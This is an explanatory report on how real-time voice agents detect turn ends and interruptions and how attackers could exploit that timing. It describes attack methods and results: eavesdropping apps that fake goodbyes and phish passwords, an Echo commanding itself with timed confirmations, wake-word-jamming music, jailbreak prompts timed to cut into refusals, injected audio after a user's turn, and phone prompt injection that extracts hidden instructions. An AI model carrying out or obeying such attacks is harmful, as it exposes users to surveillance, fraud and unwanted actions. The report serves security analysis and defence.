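# Adversarial manipulation of turn-taking, endpointing and interruption in real-time voice agents

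## How does a voice agent decide when to listen and when to speak?

A real-time voice agent is a program that holds a spoken conversation. It takes in sound from a microphone, works out a reply and plays it through a loudspeaker, ideally within a second. Such agents take restaurant bookings, reschedule medical appointments and tutor people in foreign languages. Each needs a way to decide what to say and a separate way to decide when to say it.

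People time their speech in conversation by taking turns. A turn is a stretch of talk that one party holds before another takes over, and the floor is the right to speak at a given moment. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of turn-taking back to a 1974 paper in which Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson set out its rules for human conversation. A voice agent usually has to judge from sound alone whether the user has finished, whether a new noise is an interruption, and whether to keep speaking. Anyone whose voice or loudspeaker reaches the microphone adds to that sound, which makes turn-taking a possible target for attack.

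### The main designs

A half-duplex agent either listens or speaks, while a full-duplex agent keeps listening as it speaks. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside because users can also interrupt a half-duplex agent if a small separate program monitors the microphone and cuts the loudspeaker when it detects a voice. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a speech model that users could interrupt mid-sentence, and several open imitations followed within months. Lu and colleagues classify these imitations as largely half-duplex. A keyword or a voice detector could stop them, but they produced only one stream at a time.

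Agents also differ in how they process speech. A cascaded agent uses speech recognition to turn the user's words into text, a language model to write an answer, and speech synthesis to read it aloud. A native speech model takes in and produces speech without a transcript in between, so it can use the tone and pacing that transcription loses.

Whether a voice agent is native is independent of whether it is full-duplex. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI moved from cascades to a native speech model that still relied on a separate "turn detector" to signal the end of the user's turn. OpenAI took the detector off the audio path and let the model listen and speak at once only in GPT-Live, its 2026 system. Conversely, Lu and colleagues classify FireRedChat, which the Chinese company Xiaohongshu built from separate modules, as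 full-duplex.

### One exchange, step by step

A caller to a clinic might tell its voice agent "I'd like to move my appointment", pause to look at a calendar, and add "to Thursday". *Configuring turn detection and interruptions in LiveKit Agents* (Campbell, 2026), a guide to a framework for building voice agents, reduces handling such a call to three questions. Is there speech right now? If the agent is silent, has the user finished? If the agent is talking, is the user interrupting?

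Voice activity detection decides whether each short slice of audio contains speech. According to OpenAI, the detector works from volume in the default mode of its Realtime API, which developers use to build voice agents on the company's models. It ignores who is speaking and what they mean. Because the detector triggers slightly late, the system also keeps a little audio from before the trigger to avoid losing the first syllable. The example configuration in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* keeps 300 ms.

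When the caller stops after "appointment", a silence timer starts. Endpointing means deciding that the user's turn is over, and the simplest method is to wait until the timer reaches a fixed value. In human conversation, the gap between speakers is typically about 200 ms, though Lu and colleagues give 200 to 600 ms for a clean handoff. Agents commonly wait longer than 200 ms before they begin to respond. The default wait is 500 ms in *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection*, the documentation for an older OpenAI software kit, and about 800 ms in Google's *Live API capabilities guide*.

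Suppose the caller's first phrase ends at 1.6 seconds, the pause lasts 600 ms, and the last word ends at 3.0 seconds. The timeline then depends on the threshold as follows.

| Silence threshold | After "appointment" (silence from 1.6 s to 2.2 s) | After "Thursday" (silence from 3.0 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | Turn closes at 1.8 s, with half the request missing | Turn closes at 3.2 s |
| 500 ms | Turn closes at 2.1 s, just before the caller resumes | Turn closes at 3.5 s |
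| 800 ms | Turn stays open | Turn closes at 3.8 s |
| 2,000 ms | Turn stays open | Turn closes at 5.0 s |

The silence threshold has to be longer than the longest pause within a turn to avoid cutting anyone off, but the user then has to wait that long after every turn, even one without pauses. Google recommends a threshold of 500 to 800 ms. It warns that a threshold of 100 to 200 ms splits one utterance into fragments and makes the model lose the context between them, while the delay becomes a problem from about 2,000 ms upwards.

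People largely avoid this trade-off because they anticipate the end of a sentence and prepare an answer while the other person is still speaking. A timer can start only once the speaker falls silent, and it accounts for only part of the wait. Lu and colleagues estimate that agents with a separate decision module take roughly 500 ms to respond even when the decision takes 100 ms, because running the language model and synthesising the first piece of speech add to the delay. FireRedChat's developers reported a median of 2.34 seconds to the first response.

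Endpointing by meaning is meant to distinguish a pause for thought from a finished turn. OpenAI describes a version in which a model estimates the probability that the user has finished and waits longer when that probability is low, such as after a trailing "uhhm". The clinic caller is a hard case because "I'd like to move my appointment" is a complete sentence, and a detector that uses only words may well end the turn there. Intonation could help, and the detector Campbell recommends works directly on the audio, combining words with pitch and rhythm. Silence still matters because developers also set a minimum and a maximum delay, 0.3 and 2.5 seconds in Campbell's example, and the turn ends at the maximum regardless of the detector's judgement.

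The agent may already be preparing its reply by then. By default, LiveKit's framework starts the language model before the detector has confirmed the end of the turn, and cancels the reply if the caller keeps talking.

Suppose the agent is listing Thursday's openings when the caller says "Friday, sorry". This is barge-in, speech that begins while the agent is talking and makes it stop or change what it is saying. Lu and colleagues hold that the agent should stop talking within roughly 200 ms for the exchange to feel full-duplex. If the caller had said "mm-hm" instead, the agent should have kept talking, because "mm-hm" is a backchannel, a short signal that shows attention without trying to take a turn.

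Plain voice activity detection cannot tell an interruption from a brief acknowledgement such as "mm-hm", and coughs, music and chatter in the room can also trigger it. LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling* addresses this with a second model that examines the first few hundred milliseconds of overlapping sound for cues such as how sharply it begins, how long it lasts and how its pitch moves.

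The microphone also picks up the agent's own voice. Echo cancellation estimates how much of the incoming sound is the agent's playback and subtracts it. Microsoft lists it as a built-in feature of its Voice Live interface. If enough echo remains to trigger the detector, the agent can treat its own speech as a barge-in and cut itself off.

### Four basic errors

An agent that is waiting to speak can reply too early and cut the user off, or reply too late and leave a long silence. An agent that is speaking can stop for a sound that isn't an interruption, or keep talking through a real one.

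Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the opposite kind. A longer silence threshold produces fewer early replies but more late ones, as the timeline shows. Campbell describes settings that require an interruption to reach a minimum duration or word count before the agent yields. These filter out coughs, but a two-word minimum would also filter out "stop". LiveKit can recover from some false stops. If the detector halts the agent and no transcript follows, the agent waits briefly and resumes. On noisy phone lines, callers may then hear part of a sentence twice.

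Better classifiers ease the trade-off without removing it. LiveKit reports that in its own test, after 500 ms of overlapping speech, its interruption model caught every real interruption (100% recall), and 86% of the sounds it flagged were real interruptions (86% precision). The model also rejected 51% of the barge-ins that plain voice activity detection would have accepted. LiveKit trained it on one-on-one conversations between people with noise mixed in, so these figures may not hold in a room where a second person is speaking clearly.

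### How people cope with agents that respond to everything

*Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) examines how these errors affect ordinary talk, using conversation analysis, which relies on close transcription of recorded encounters. It compares 2022 video of museum visitors with the robot Pepper to 2025 video of people at home using ChatGPT's "advanced voice mode" on a phone while they played cards or read the newspaper. Pepper ran on scripted rules and ChatGPT on a large language model, but in both settings people shaped their talk around the risk that anything they said within earshot might set off an unwanted response. The paper calls this the "omnirelevance" of speech.

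The likely cause is the silence timer. Pepper relies purely on silence to detect the end of a turn. OpenAI had not disclosed how advanced voice mode detected it, but Rudaz and colleagues infer the same method from the company's developer documentation and from users' complaints about interruptions at short pauses. Under this rule, an "uh huh" addressed to nobody in particular counts as a turn because it is speech followed by silence.

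In earlier studies reviewed in the paper, users adapted to robots by learning to speak only in the narrow windows when the robot could hear them, and by adjusting their wording and timing into what one team named "robot speak". Close analysis of a few encounters can show that this happens but not how often, and the recordings predate GPT-Live. The paper also suggests that better microphones and speech recognition could cause problems, because agents would pick up more of the surrounding talk and more of it could count as input.

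### Five states and eleven transitions

To describe what an agent is doing at any instant, Lu and colleagues define five decision states and eleven transitions between them.

| State | What is happening | Where it can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nobody is speaking | Listen, when the user starts; Speak, when the agent opens a turn itself |
| Listen | Only the user is speaking | Speak, when the turn ends; Wait, when the user hesitates |
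| Wait | The agent holds back because the user seems unfinished | Speak, when the user completes the thought; Listen, when the user talks on |
| Speak | Only the agent is speaking | Idle, when it finishes; Dual, when other sound overlaps |
| Dual | The agent is speaking and so is someone else | Listen, for a real interruption; Speak, for a backchannel; Speak, for third-party speech or noise |

Third-party speech is speech the microphone picks up from a source other than the agent's user, such as a colleague, a television or another device. The survey treats it as a separate transition because the agent has to know who is talking to respond correctly, which means ignoring the speech and carrying on.

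Each of the four errors corresponds to a wrong move in this scheme. In an early reply, the agent goes from Listen to Speak when it should have gone to Wait. In a late reply, it stays too long in Listen or Wait. In a false stop, it goes from Dual to Listen when it should have kept speaking, and in a missed interruption, it keeps speaking when it should have gone to Listen. Half-duplex agents have no real Dual state, so any overlapping sound sends them straight to Listen, whether it is a backchannel, a bystander's voice or a genuine interruption.

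A full-duplex design allows the finer distinctions but does not guarantee them. Lu and colleagues stress that two systems that can both reach Dual may handle backchannels differently, depending on the conversations in their training data. Of the eight systems whose documented abilities they compare, only FireRedChat is claimed to reject third-party speech, using a voice activity detector conditioned on the user's voice. The others may also handle such speech, but their developers have not documented this.

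### Where the decision sits

The survey also sorts systems by which part of the software makes the decision. In some, such as FireRedChat, a module outside the language model makes it. In others, a small predictor makes it by reading the language model's internal state. Alibaba's MinMo uses such a predictor to choose between responding and waiting while the agent is silent, and between barge-in and backchannel while it speaks. In a third group, the decision is part of the stream of tokens, the small units that the model emits one after another. The survey's top level, a continuous representation shared by both speakers' streams, has no published example.

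Anyone who wants to check a token-level decision needs a further distinction. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that mark their turn-taking explicitly from those that leave it implicit in the audio. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, is implicit. Every 80 ms it predicts the next slice of both the user's audio and its own, and when the user starts talking, its own stream goes silent. It never outputs a decision that someone could inspect or constrain.

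Chen and colleagues instead built a system that marks turn changes explicitly. It also works in 80 ms steps, but at each one it emits a token that can be a piece of a word, a pause, or a marker for taking or yielding the floor. A fixed set of rules removes illegal options before the model draws its next token. For instance, while the agent is silent, it can only stay silent or take the floor.

A separate detector is probably the easiest to audit, since developers can log its score, its threshold and the moment it fired. Campbell recommends replaying sessions to see exactly when turns closed and interruptions triggered. Control tokens leave a similar record. Where the decision is implicit, an investigator has to infer it from the silences in the recording. Even an explicit log shows when the decision was made but not why, because a neural network still produces the score or the token.

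GPT-Live has a partial substitute for such a log. Uberti and Malkani explain that ChatGPT's display, its analytics and parts of its safety infrastructure still require discrete turns, so a server reconstructs them from partial transcripts and timing. The newest message's text, timing and speaker label can change as more speech arrives. The result is a usable record of whose turn it was, but it is an estimate made alongside the model's decisions, and overlapping speech can leave it ambiguous.

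### What developers can set today

OpenAI's Realtime API and Google's Live API both let developers tune turn detection. OpenAI's default is the silence-based mode, in which developers can adjust the volume threshold and silence duration. Its meaning-based mode has an "eagerness" setting that ranges from low, which gives users time to think, to high, which ends turns as soon as possible. Separate switches control whether the end of a turn triggers a reply and whether new speech interrupts a reply in progress. Developers can also disable turn detection.

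Google's guide for the Gemini 3.8 Live models lists settings for silence duration and for sensitivity to the start and end of speech. An application can instead mark the start and end of speech itself, and another option lets the model stay silent when the audio is irrelevant. Google's documentation defines "prefix padding" in two ways. The guide defines it as the amount of audio kept from before the detected speech, while *Interface AutomaticActivityDetection* defines it as how long speech must last before the system registers that someone has started talking, which would make it a filter against short noises. Neither company's guide lists a setting that ties turn detection to one person's voice.

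GPT-Live, which OpenAI opened to developers in September 2026, works differently. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* lists no silence threshold among the configuration fields, and transcripts arrive as time-stamped fragments with no event to mark a completed turn. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which says the model natively supports turn detection. The same announcement reports that the language-tutoring company Speak found the model interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems.

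Developers write policies in plain language instead of using numerical settings, telling the model how often to use backchannels, to stop when the user interrupts, or to ignore coughs and nearby conversation. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* cautions that these instructions don't precisely control when the model stops speaking, and that it may talk briefly after an interruption. If an application requires silence, OpenAI advises developers to enforce it by controlling playback themselves.

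## Who could attack turn-taking, and what would they gain?

Early replies, late replies, false stops and missed interruptions all happen by accident, but an attacker tries to cause one deliberately when it would help them. If a noise makes the clinic's agent end the caller's turn early, the agent may book the wrong day. If a stranger says "yes" just after the agent asks for confirmation, the agent may take it for the caller's answer.

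### What counts as a turn-taking attack

A turn-taking attack depends on when a sound arrives or which speaker's turn the agent assigns it to. If an attack would work just as well with the sound arriving at another moment and the agent knowing who made it, it isn't a turn-taking attack.

The definition excludes ordinary spoken jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such attacks by what they alter: the words, the manner of speaking, the waveform, or the model's internal representation of the sound. The researchers tested several on ten open models with 100 harmful requests. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's goal is met, was 7.1% when a synthetic voice read the requests aloud. It rose to 37.6% when a story framed the request,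 and to 45.8% when the attacker could try many accents, emotions and speaking rates until one worked. In each case the model received a complete request before answering, so timing played no part.

*DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. It tested four full-duplex models by playing short spoken prompts at different moments around a harmful request. With two of the models, the most effective prompt produced more harmful answers both when it interrupted the response and when it came afterwards as an ordinary follow-up, so only the difference between those two results can be attributed to turn-taking. The interruption worked better than the follow-up on one set of requests, but not consistently on the other.

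The attribution half of the definition is broad. It covers a stranger who shouts an order at an idle smart speaker, because the order works only if the device attributes it to its user. It does not cover a command hidden in a recording that the user asks the agent to summarise, because the agent correctly treats the recording as material from the user but wrongly obeys the command in it.

### Where the attacker stands

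Attackers differ in what they know about the model. *Sok* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on voice-controlled systems, distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full access to the model's internal parameters, from grey-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, and black-box attackers, who have none. Attackers of commercial products are usually black-box. The survey also assumes that the attacker may own the same device as the victim, which helps a good deal with timing because the attacker can measure how long the device waits before replying. OpenAI and Google also publish their default silence thresholds.

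**The user** hears everything the agent says and can speak at any moment. A hostile user usually wants something the agent won't give, so the natural target is a refusal. One version of the attack by Roh and colleagues requires knowing only when the harmful request ends, which the user knows because they spoke it. Another version monitors the text the model generates alongside its speech, waits for a refusal phrase, and plays the prompt at the next 80 ms step. That text was unavailable for one of the four models. A person could also listen for the refusal and interrupt by ear, though later and less precisely.

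**A bystander**, or someone who controls a nearby loudspeaker, can often hear both sides of the conversation and time an attack accordingly. The attacker's sound has to reach the microphone clearly enough to register, and the user may hear it too. The bystander need not be a stranger. John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich told Threatpost in 2022 that people in domestic violence situations were most at risk from an attack on Amazon's speakers. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) assumes a far better informed attacker and studies white-box attacks that hijack, mute or jailbreak a full-duplex agent with barely audible changes to the user's audio.

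**A recording or broadcast** can reach many devices at once but gets no feedback from them. It can't be timed to a pause or a confirmation question, so it has to work whenever it arrives or else play continuously. The operator of a live stream can change the content while it plays, but still has to guess at the timing unless they can hear the replies.

**Another participant in a call** can hear the agent and the user clearly, and has an ordinary reason to be talking. If the call service mixes all the voices into one stream, the agent can tell them apart only by how they sound and what they say. The participant may know only how the model behaves on the call, but that includes how quickly it answers and what makes it stop.

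**A malicious app on the assistant** operates remotely, from its developer's server. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) describes how third-party apps worked on Amazon's and Google's smart speakers. The company's servers turned the user's speech into text and sent the text to the app. The app never received the raw sound, and it received text only while its session was open. But it chose what the assistant said next and could usually decide whether the session continued, without any knowledge of the speech model.

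### What an attacker could gain at each boundary

The table lists possible routes to six kinds of gain. "Overlap" means someone else is audible while the agent speaks, and "the agent's turn" covers attacks on or through the agent's own output. A dash means there is no obvious route.

| Gain | End of the user's turn | Overlap | The agent's turn | The silence after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | Someone adds speech before the turn closes | The agent accepts another voice as a barge-in | The agent's loudspeaker plays a command | A stranger speaks first and passes for the user |
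| Lost correction | The turn closes before "sorry, Friday" | Noise covers the correction | – | The user's "stop" goes to a malicious app |
| Weakened refusal | A prompt arrives just as the request ends | A prompt cuts into the refusal | – | A follow-up prompt arrives, an ordinary jailbreak unless timing matters |
| Forced action | The agent acts on half a request | A "yes" lands on the confirmation question | The agent's loudspeaker orders a purchase | A "yes" lands just after the question |
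| Silence | Noise keeps the turn open, so no reply comes | False barge-ins keep cutting the agent off | Altered audio makes the model produce silence | Noise starts a new user turn that never closes |
| Endless speech | – | The agent takes real interruptions for backchannels | An app holds the turn with long output | Noise keeps triggering new replies |

The same error can do very different amounts of harm. A user can correct a wrong answer in the next turn, but the correction may come too late if the agent has already made a tool call (a request to outside software, such as a payment service).

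The best-documented attacks on earlier voice assistants also aimed to eavesdrop on users, which became possible when a session stayed open after the user thought the conversation was over.

### Apps that pretended to leave

Amazon and Google let outside developers build voice apps, which Amazon calls skills and Google called actions. Once a user opened one, it handled the conversation until its session ended. In 2018 Checkmarx's *Amazon Echo Research* described a calculator app for Amazon's Alexa that kept recording after the user had finished with it. Alexa normally closed a silent session after 8 seconds. SecurityWeek reported that an inaudible prompt doubled this to 16 seconds, and that the app could continue for as long as it picked up words. Amazon responded by checking for eavesdropping apps during certification and by looking for silent prompts and unusually long sessions.

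Zhang and colleagues found that most users could not reliably tell when an app had closed. In their survey of 156 smart speaker owners, 78% judged it by what they heard, such as "Goodbye" or silence, rather than by the light on the device. A malicious app could fake both. The team's test app said goodbye and then stayed open for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google's assistant, even if nobody spoke, and any speech in the room extended that time.

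Saying "stop" did not reliably close an app. Of the Alexa users surveyed, 91% used that word, but Alexa passed it to the running app and relied on the app to close itself. Only "exit", which 14% used, made Alexa force the app to close. Google's assistant marked a change of app with special sounds and a distinct voice. The researchers' own app played recordings of these, and participants didn't notice.

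*Smart Spies* (2019), from the German security company SRLabs, demonstrated the problem using apps that had passed Amazon's and Google's reviews. The apps gave a false error message or a false goodbye, then stayed silent while remaining active. Some later asked for the user's password, supposedly for a security update, while others eavesdropped. On Google Home, the attacker received a transcript of the conversation until about 30 seconds passed without speech. The more limited Alexa version lasted several seconds and captured only sentences that began with a word the attacker had chosen beforehand.

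These attacks meet the definition through attribution, because the device treated a conversation between people in the room as a turn addressed to the app.

The companies' first fixes were incomplete. According to HKCERT's *Alexa and Google Home devices leveraged to phish and eavesdrop on users*, both had vetted apps on submission but not when developers later changed them. In October 2019, Google said it had removed the researchers' apps and was adding further safeguards, and Amazon said it had introduced measures to detect and reject such behaviour.

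SRLabs tried again that December. Its managing director, Karsten Nohl, told Threatpost that the companies took the apps down after several days but then approved them again unchanged. Amazon had also tried to stop apps from overriding the "stop" command, but SRLabs could still override it about half the time. Nohl called Amazon's changes "comically ineffective". Amazon replied that it had found and removed the new phishing apps before SRLabs reported them. Both accounts can be true, since an app that is live for several days can collect passwords before anyone removes it.

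### An Echo that commanded itself

*Alexa Versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) describes an attack that made Amazon's Echo speakers obey commands from their own loudspeakers. The attacker either paired a phone or laptop with the Echo over Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds in the room and needed no PIN, or got the user to open a radio app that streamed the commands. The Echo played a recording of its wake word, which activates it, followed by an instruction, and treated this audio as the user's turn.

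The method worked in 14 of 15 attempts to switch off lights, 11 of 15 phone calls, 8 of 9 calendar changes and all 5 purchases. The samples are small and come from the researchers' own accounts and devices, but the actions have real consequences. When an action required confirmation, the attacker added a "yes" about six seconds after the request, which gave Alexa time to ask its question. A confirmation step gives little protection if the agent accepts the answer from anyone who speaks at the right time.

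The Echo had one partial defence, probably by accident. When it detected the wake word, it lowered its own playback volume, as it would for a real user, which made the rest of the command quieter. At medium volume, none of the best-performing synthetic voices could get it to dial a phone number. A separate flaw let the attacker keep the volume up, and the best voice then succeeded in roughly 40% to 100% of attempts, depending on where the device stood.

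The researchers also used a malicious app that could stay open without user input for more than an hour, instead of the usual eight seconds. It intercepted all 41 commands that people gave in three volunteer households. Everyone noticed slow or wrong replies but attributed them to a bug, and only one person restarted the device. The attacker's spoken commands were harder to hide. People in the same room and most people in the next room heard them, so an attacker would have to wait until nobody was near.

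Amazon learned of the flaws in January 2021 and rated them "Medium". INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10, or "critical". In March 2022 Amazon told Threatpost that it had stopped apps from using long silences to wake the device remotely, and that it monitored live apps for silent prompts. Its statement did not mention the Bluetooth route. Esposito and colleagues recommended having the assistant check its own output for the wake word and ignore any match, which would prevent the false turn however the audio reached the loudspeaker.

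### Music that jammed the wake word

Attackers can also keep a user's turn from starting. In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) generated guitar-like music that stopped an Echo from recognising "Alexa". They had no access to Amazon's detector, so they built an imitation from the general design that Amazon's researchers had published, and optimised the music against it. When played through a loudspeaker in a home, the music cut the real detector's F1 score from 92.5% to 11.0%. The F1 score combines the share of wake words a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct.

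The Echo responded to none of 90 attempts when the music began one second before the wake word, but to all 90 when it began one second after. Ordinary guitar music at the same volume had almost no effect, so loudness alone doesn't explain the failure.

The attack therefore meets the definition, although it doesn't require skilled timing. Music on a continuous loop worked nearly as well, with 4 responses in 90 attempts, and an attacker can play a loop without listening to the conversation. The result doesn't carry over directly to an agent in mid-conversation, because that agent doesn't need a wake word for each turn. To silence it, an attacker would have to interfere with its turn detection or with the model itself.

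### Exploitation outside the laboratory

The clearest case outside research is a Burger King television advert from April 2017, which set off Google Home speakers in viewers' homes by playing their wake phrase and a question about the Whopper. The advert meets the definition through attribution, because the speakers treated a broadcast voice as their user's, but it didn't depend on careful timing. There appears to be no documented case outside research that does.

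There is little evidence that anyone has exploited the other weaknesses. TechSpot's *SRLabs finds new smart speaker vulnerabilities that turn them into spying devices* reported no evidence that anyone except the researchers had used the 2019 voice-app exploits. Esposito and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of more than 90,000 Alexa skills that found no systematic use of lookalike names to trick people into opening the wrong app. That is only indirect evidence about false goodbyes, because they depend on what an app does once it is open, which its developer can change after review.

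Zhang and colleagues did show that real users create opportunities for this attack. They published harmless sleep-sound apps on Amazon's store, and about 2,700 people used them in a month. The apps received roughly 21,000 commands, including attempts to stop the app or switch to another one. A malicious app could have faked a handover at those moments.

Telephone agents are a more current target, since anyone with the number can call them. *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, Willie Zhang's poster at the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON 34, presents an open-source tool that places real calls to AI voice agents. The tool speaks attack scenarios in a synthetic voice and searches the transcripts for signs of success, such as an agent revealing its hidden instructions or information about other callers. The poster's abstract gives no success rates and does not mention timing. The caller in these tests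 is the agent's user and speaks during the user's turn, so these attacks are ordinary prompt injection unless their timing changes the outcome.

The shortage of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A cut-off sentence or a misplaced "yes" looks much like an everyday fault, and the volunteers in the Echo study blamed a bug during an attack. A transcript without timings or reliable speaker labels would do little to help an investigator tell an attack from a fault.

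## Can an attacker change where the user's turn ends?

An agent acts on what it has heard by the time it decides the user has finished, so changing when the turn ends can change the request even if the agent recognises every word correctly. An attacker could end the turn before the user adds a correction, keep it open to delay the reply, or add sound to the end of it. Most of the evidence on early endings comes from accidental cutoffs. The most detailed work on added sound describes an attack called AudioJailbreak.

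### Ending the turn early

Suppose a payment agent ends the user's turn after 500 ms of silence. The user says "Pay Anna fifty", pauses for 700 ms, and then says "no, fifteen".

| Time after "fifty" | What happens | What the agent has heard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The user pauses and the silence timer starts | "Pay Anna fifty" |
| 500 ms | The timer runs out and the turn closes | "Pay Anna fifty" |
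| 500 to 700 ms | The agent can send the payment | "Pay Anna fifty" |
| 700 ms | The user speaks again | "Pay Anna fifty", then "no" in a new turn |

At 500 ms the agent has a clear, complete instruction to pay the wrong amount. If sending the payment takes more than 200 ms, the correction may arrive first. But the correction belongs to a new turn, so the agent has to recognize that it changes a request already in progress.

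A detector that uses meaning to detect the end of a turn may not help, because "Pay Anna fifty" is already a complete sentence, as is the clinic caller's "I'd like to move my appointment".

The early ending causes harm only when the agent acts on it. In *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between judging that speech seems to have stopped and deciding that the agent knows enough to act, which they call commitment. An agent that treats the two as one event pays fifty at the first long pause, even if the user hasn't finished speaking.

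Pauses of this length are common. In the Turkish conversations analysed in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), the median pause inside a turn was 0.50 seconds, so a 500 ms timer would end the turn during about half of those pauses. To interrupt at most 10% of pauses, a fixed timer had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn. A language model trained to judge from the words whether the speaker had finished shortened that wait by only about 0.1 seconds. *TurnBench* (2026), which compares detectors on several kinds of conversation, also reports that detectors that rely on sound alone end turns too early. OpenAI's silence-based and meaning-based modes had sharply different false-alarm rates, although they differ only in how they detect the end of a turn.

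It is harder to see how an attacker could make the user's turn end early. Playing a sound is a poor way to trigger a silence timer, because the sound breaks the silence. An attacker could distract the user into pausing, or try to stop the detector from registering the user's next word, much as the adversarial music stopped an Echo from recognising "Alexa". If the detector relies on the meaning of the words, a bystander could say "that's all" while the user pauses. No published work appears to test any of these attacks. A hostile user has an easier task, because they can choose where to pause, for instance so that the harmful part of a request comes last.

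### Tool calls when speakers hesitate or change their minds

The best measurements of premature action are in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026). They recorded 12 people making 100 requests with natural hesitations, false starts and corrections, and played the recordings to six voice agents. Each request required the agent to call simulated tools for tasks such as booking flights or changing a payment account. A task counted as complete only if the agent called exactly the right tools with the right details.

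No attacker took part, so the results measure only accidental effects. They still show how much an agent's actions can depend on where a speaker pauses.

| Agent | Tasks completed when the speaker paused | Tasks completed when the speaker made a correction | Rate of tool calls before the user finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 55.6% | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 44.4% | 47.1% | 17.9% |
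| Gemini Live 3.1 | 50.0% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| Grok | 33.3% | 29.4% | 41.6% |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 33.3% | 35.3% | 23.2% |
| Cascaded agent | 44.4% | 17.6% | Not reported |

Pauses alone explain only some of the failures. GPT-Realtime completed 60% of all tasks and the cascaded agent 45%, so neither did much worse than usual when the speaker paused. Corrections hurt the cascaded agent far more. Its speech recogniser could finalise the original words before the correction arrived, in which case the language model never received the correction. The samples are small. The correction scores match fractions of 17 recordings, although Lin and colleagues count 21 scenarios with a correction. With 17 recordings, each one changes a score by about six percentage points.

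In a request similar to the payment example, a traveller asked for a flight to Rome on June 1 and, before finishing, changed this to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called the flight search 2.27 seconds before the traveller stopped speaking and searched for Rome. GPT-Realtime waited until 2.55 seconds after the traveller stopped and used the new city and date. Ultravox also searched early, 0.18 seconds before the end, but still searched for Milan.

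The user may get no warning that an agent has acted early. Grok made the most early tool calls but talked over users in only 25.5% of cases, compared with 47.9% for Ultravox. Lin and colleagues conclude that Grok tended to start work silently while the user was still talking. An early flight search does little harm because the agent can repeat it, but if the agent makes a payment early, the user could finish correcting the request without knowing that the money had already been sent.

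An agent that speaks too soon can still act on the full request if it keeps listening. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system that often gave a short acknowledgement when the user paused, before calling any tool. The same benchmark counted this as an interruption, but the later tool call usually reflected everything the user had said. GPT-Realtime, using OpenAI's meaning-based turn detection, again came first on almost every measure among the full-duplex models compared.

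### Holding the turn open

Background speech has the opposite effect on a silence timer. Suppose a television presenter starts talking 300 ms after the user says "Pay Anna fifty". A detector that reacts to any voice restarts its timer, so the turn stays open past 500 ms and the agent receives the correction "no, fifteen" before paying the wrong amount. But if the presenter keeps talking after the correction, the agent doesn't make the payment until the television has been silent for 500 ms.

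A maximum waiting time solves this only if the timer keeps running during the background speech. A timer that measures silence restarts with each new word from the television.

A more direct remedy is to listen only for the user's own voice. *FireRedChat* (2025) tests a speaker-specific detector by inserting a second voice within one second of the end of the user's speech, when it could most easily extend the turn. The paper reports that the detector greatly reduced false interruptions from other speakers and noise. However, the second voice was 20 decibels quieter than the user's, or a hundredth of its power. That is a reasonable model of someone talking across the room, but an attacker could place a loudspeaker next to the microphone and play the voice as loudly as the user speaks.

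Keeping the turn open also gives an attacker more time to add speech to it. If the agent transcribes a television along with the user, the television's words become part of the request.

### Adding sound after the user stops

In the payment example, a bystander who says "thousand" during the pause could turn fifty into fifty thousand if the agent attributes the word to the user. The user would also hear it and might object. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a less obvious version in which the attacker plays a specially prepared sound just after the user finishes speaking.

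The attacker does not know what the user will say or for how long. A nearby device uses voice activity detection to detect when the user stops, then immediately plays the sound through a loudspeaker. An earlier attack, *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), instead played short sounds during a spoken command to change the output of commercial speech recognisers. In the later attack, Chen and colleagues waited for the user to stop, partly because people who hear another sound over their own voice may pause and repeat themselves.

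The researchers prepared sounds for eight open speech models, using white-box access to each. In the main test, the user asked an ordinary question, and the attack succeeded if the model answered with a rude refusal they had chosen beforehand. Although the attack is named a jailbreak, the victim is the user, because the model refuses a harmless request, whereas a jailbreak usually makes a model grant a forbidden one.

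The plainest version of the sound was a spoken order to give that refusal. Other versions disguised the order by speeding it up, or replaced it with altered recordings of harmless speech, everyday noises or music. All of them succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the open models. In an online survey, 30 people judged that about 90% of the altered noises and music contained no instruction. But they heard the clips in isolation, and a burst of music right after a user's own question might still seem odd.

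### The race between two detectors

The attacker's device and the agent both listen for the end of the user's speech, and the attacker wants the sound to start before the agent closes the turn. On the researchers' equipment, which used an ordinary smart speaker, the sound started an average of 25 ms after the user stopped speaking. When they varied this delay from 0 to 100 ms on one model, Qwen-Audio, the attack still worked nearly every time. It also worked with sounds as short as half a second, although at that length the success rate of the sped-up version fell to somewhat above 80%, while the other versions stayed at 100%.

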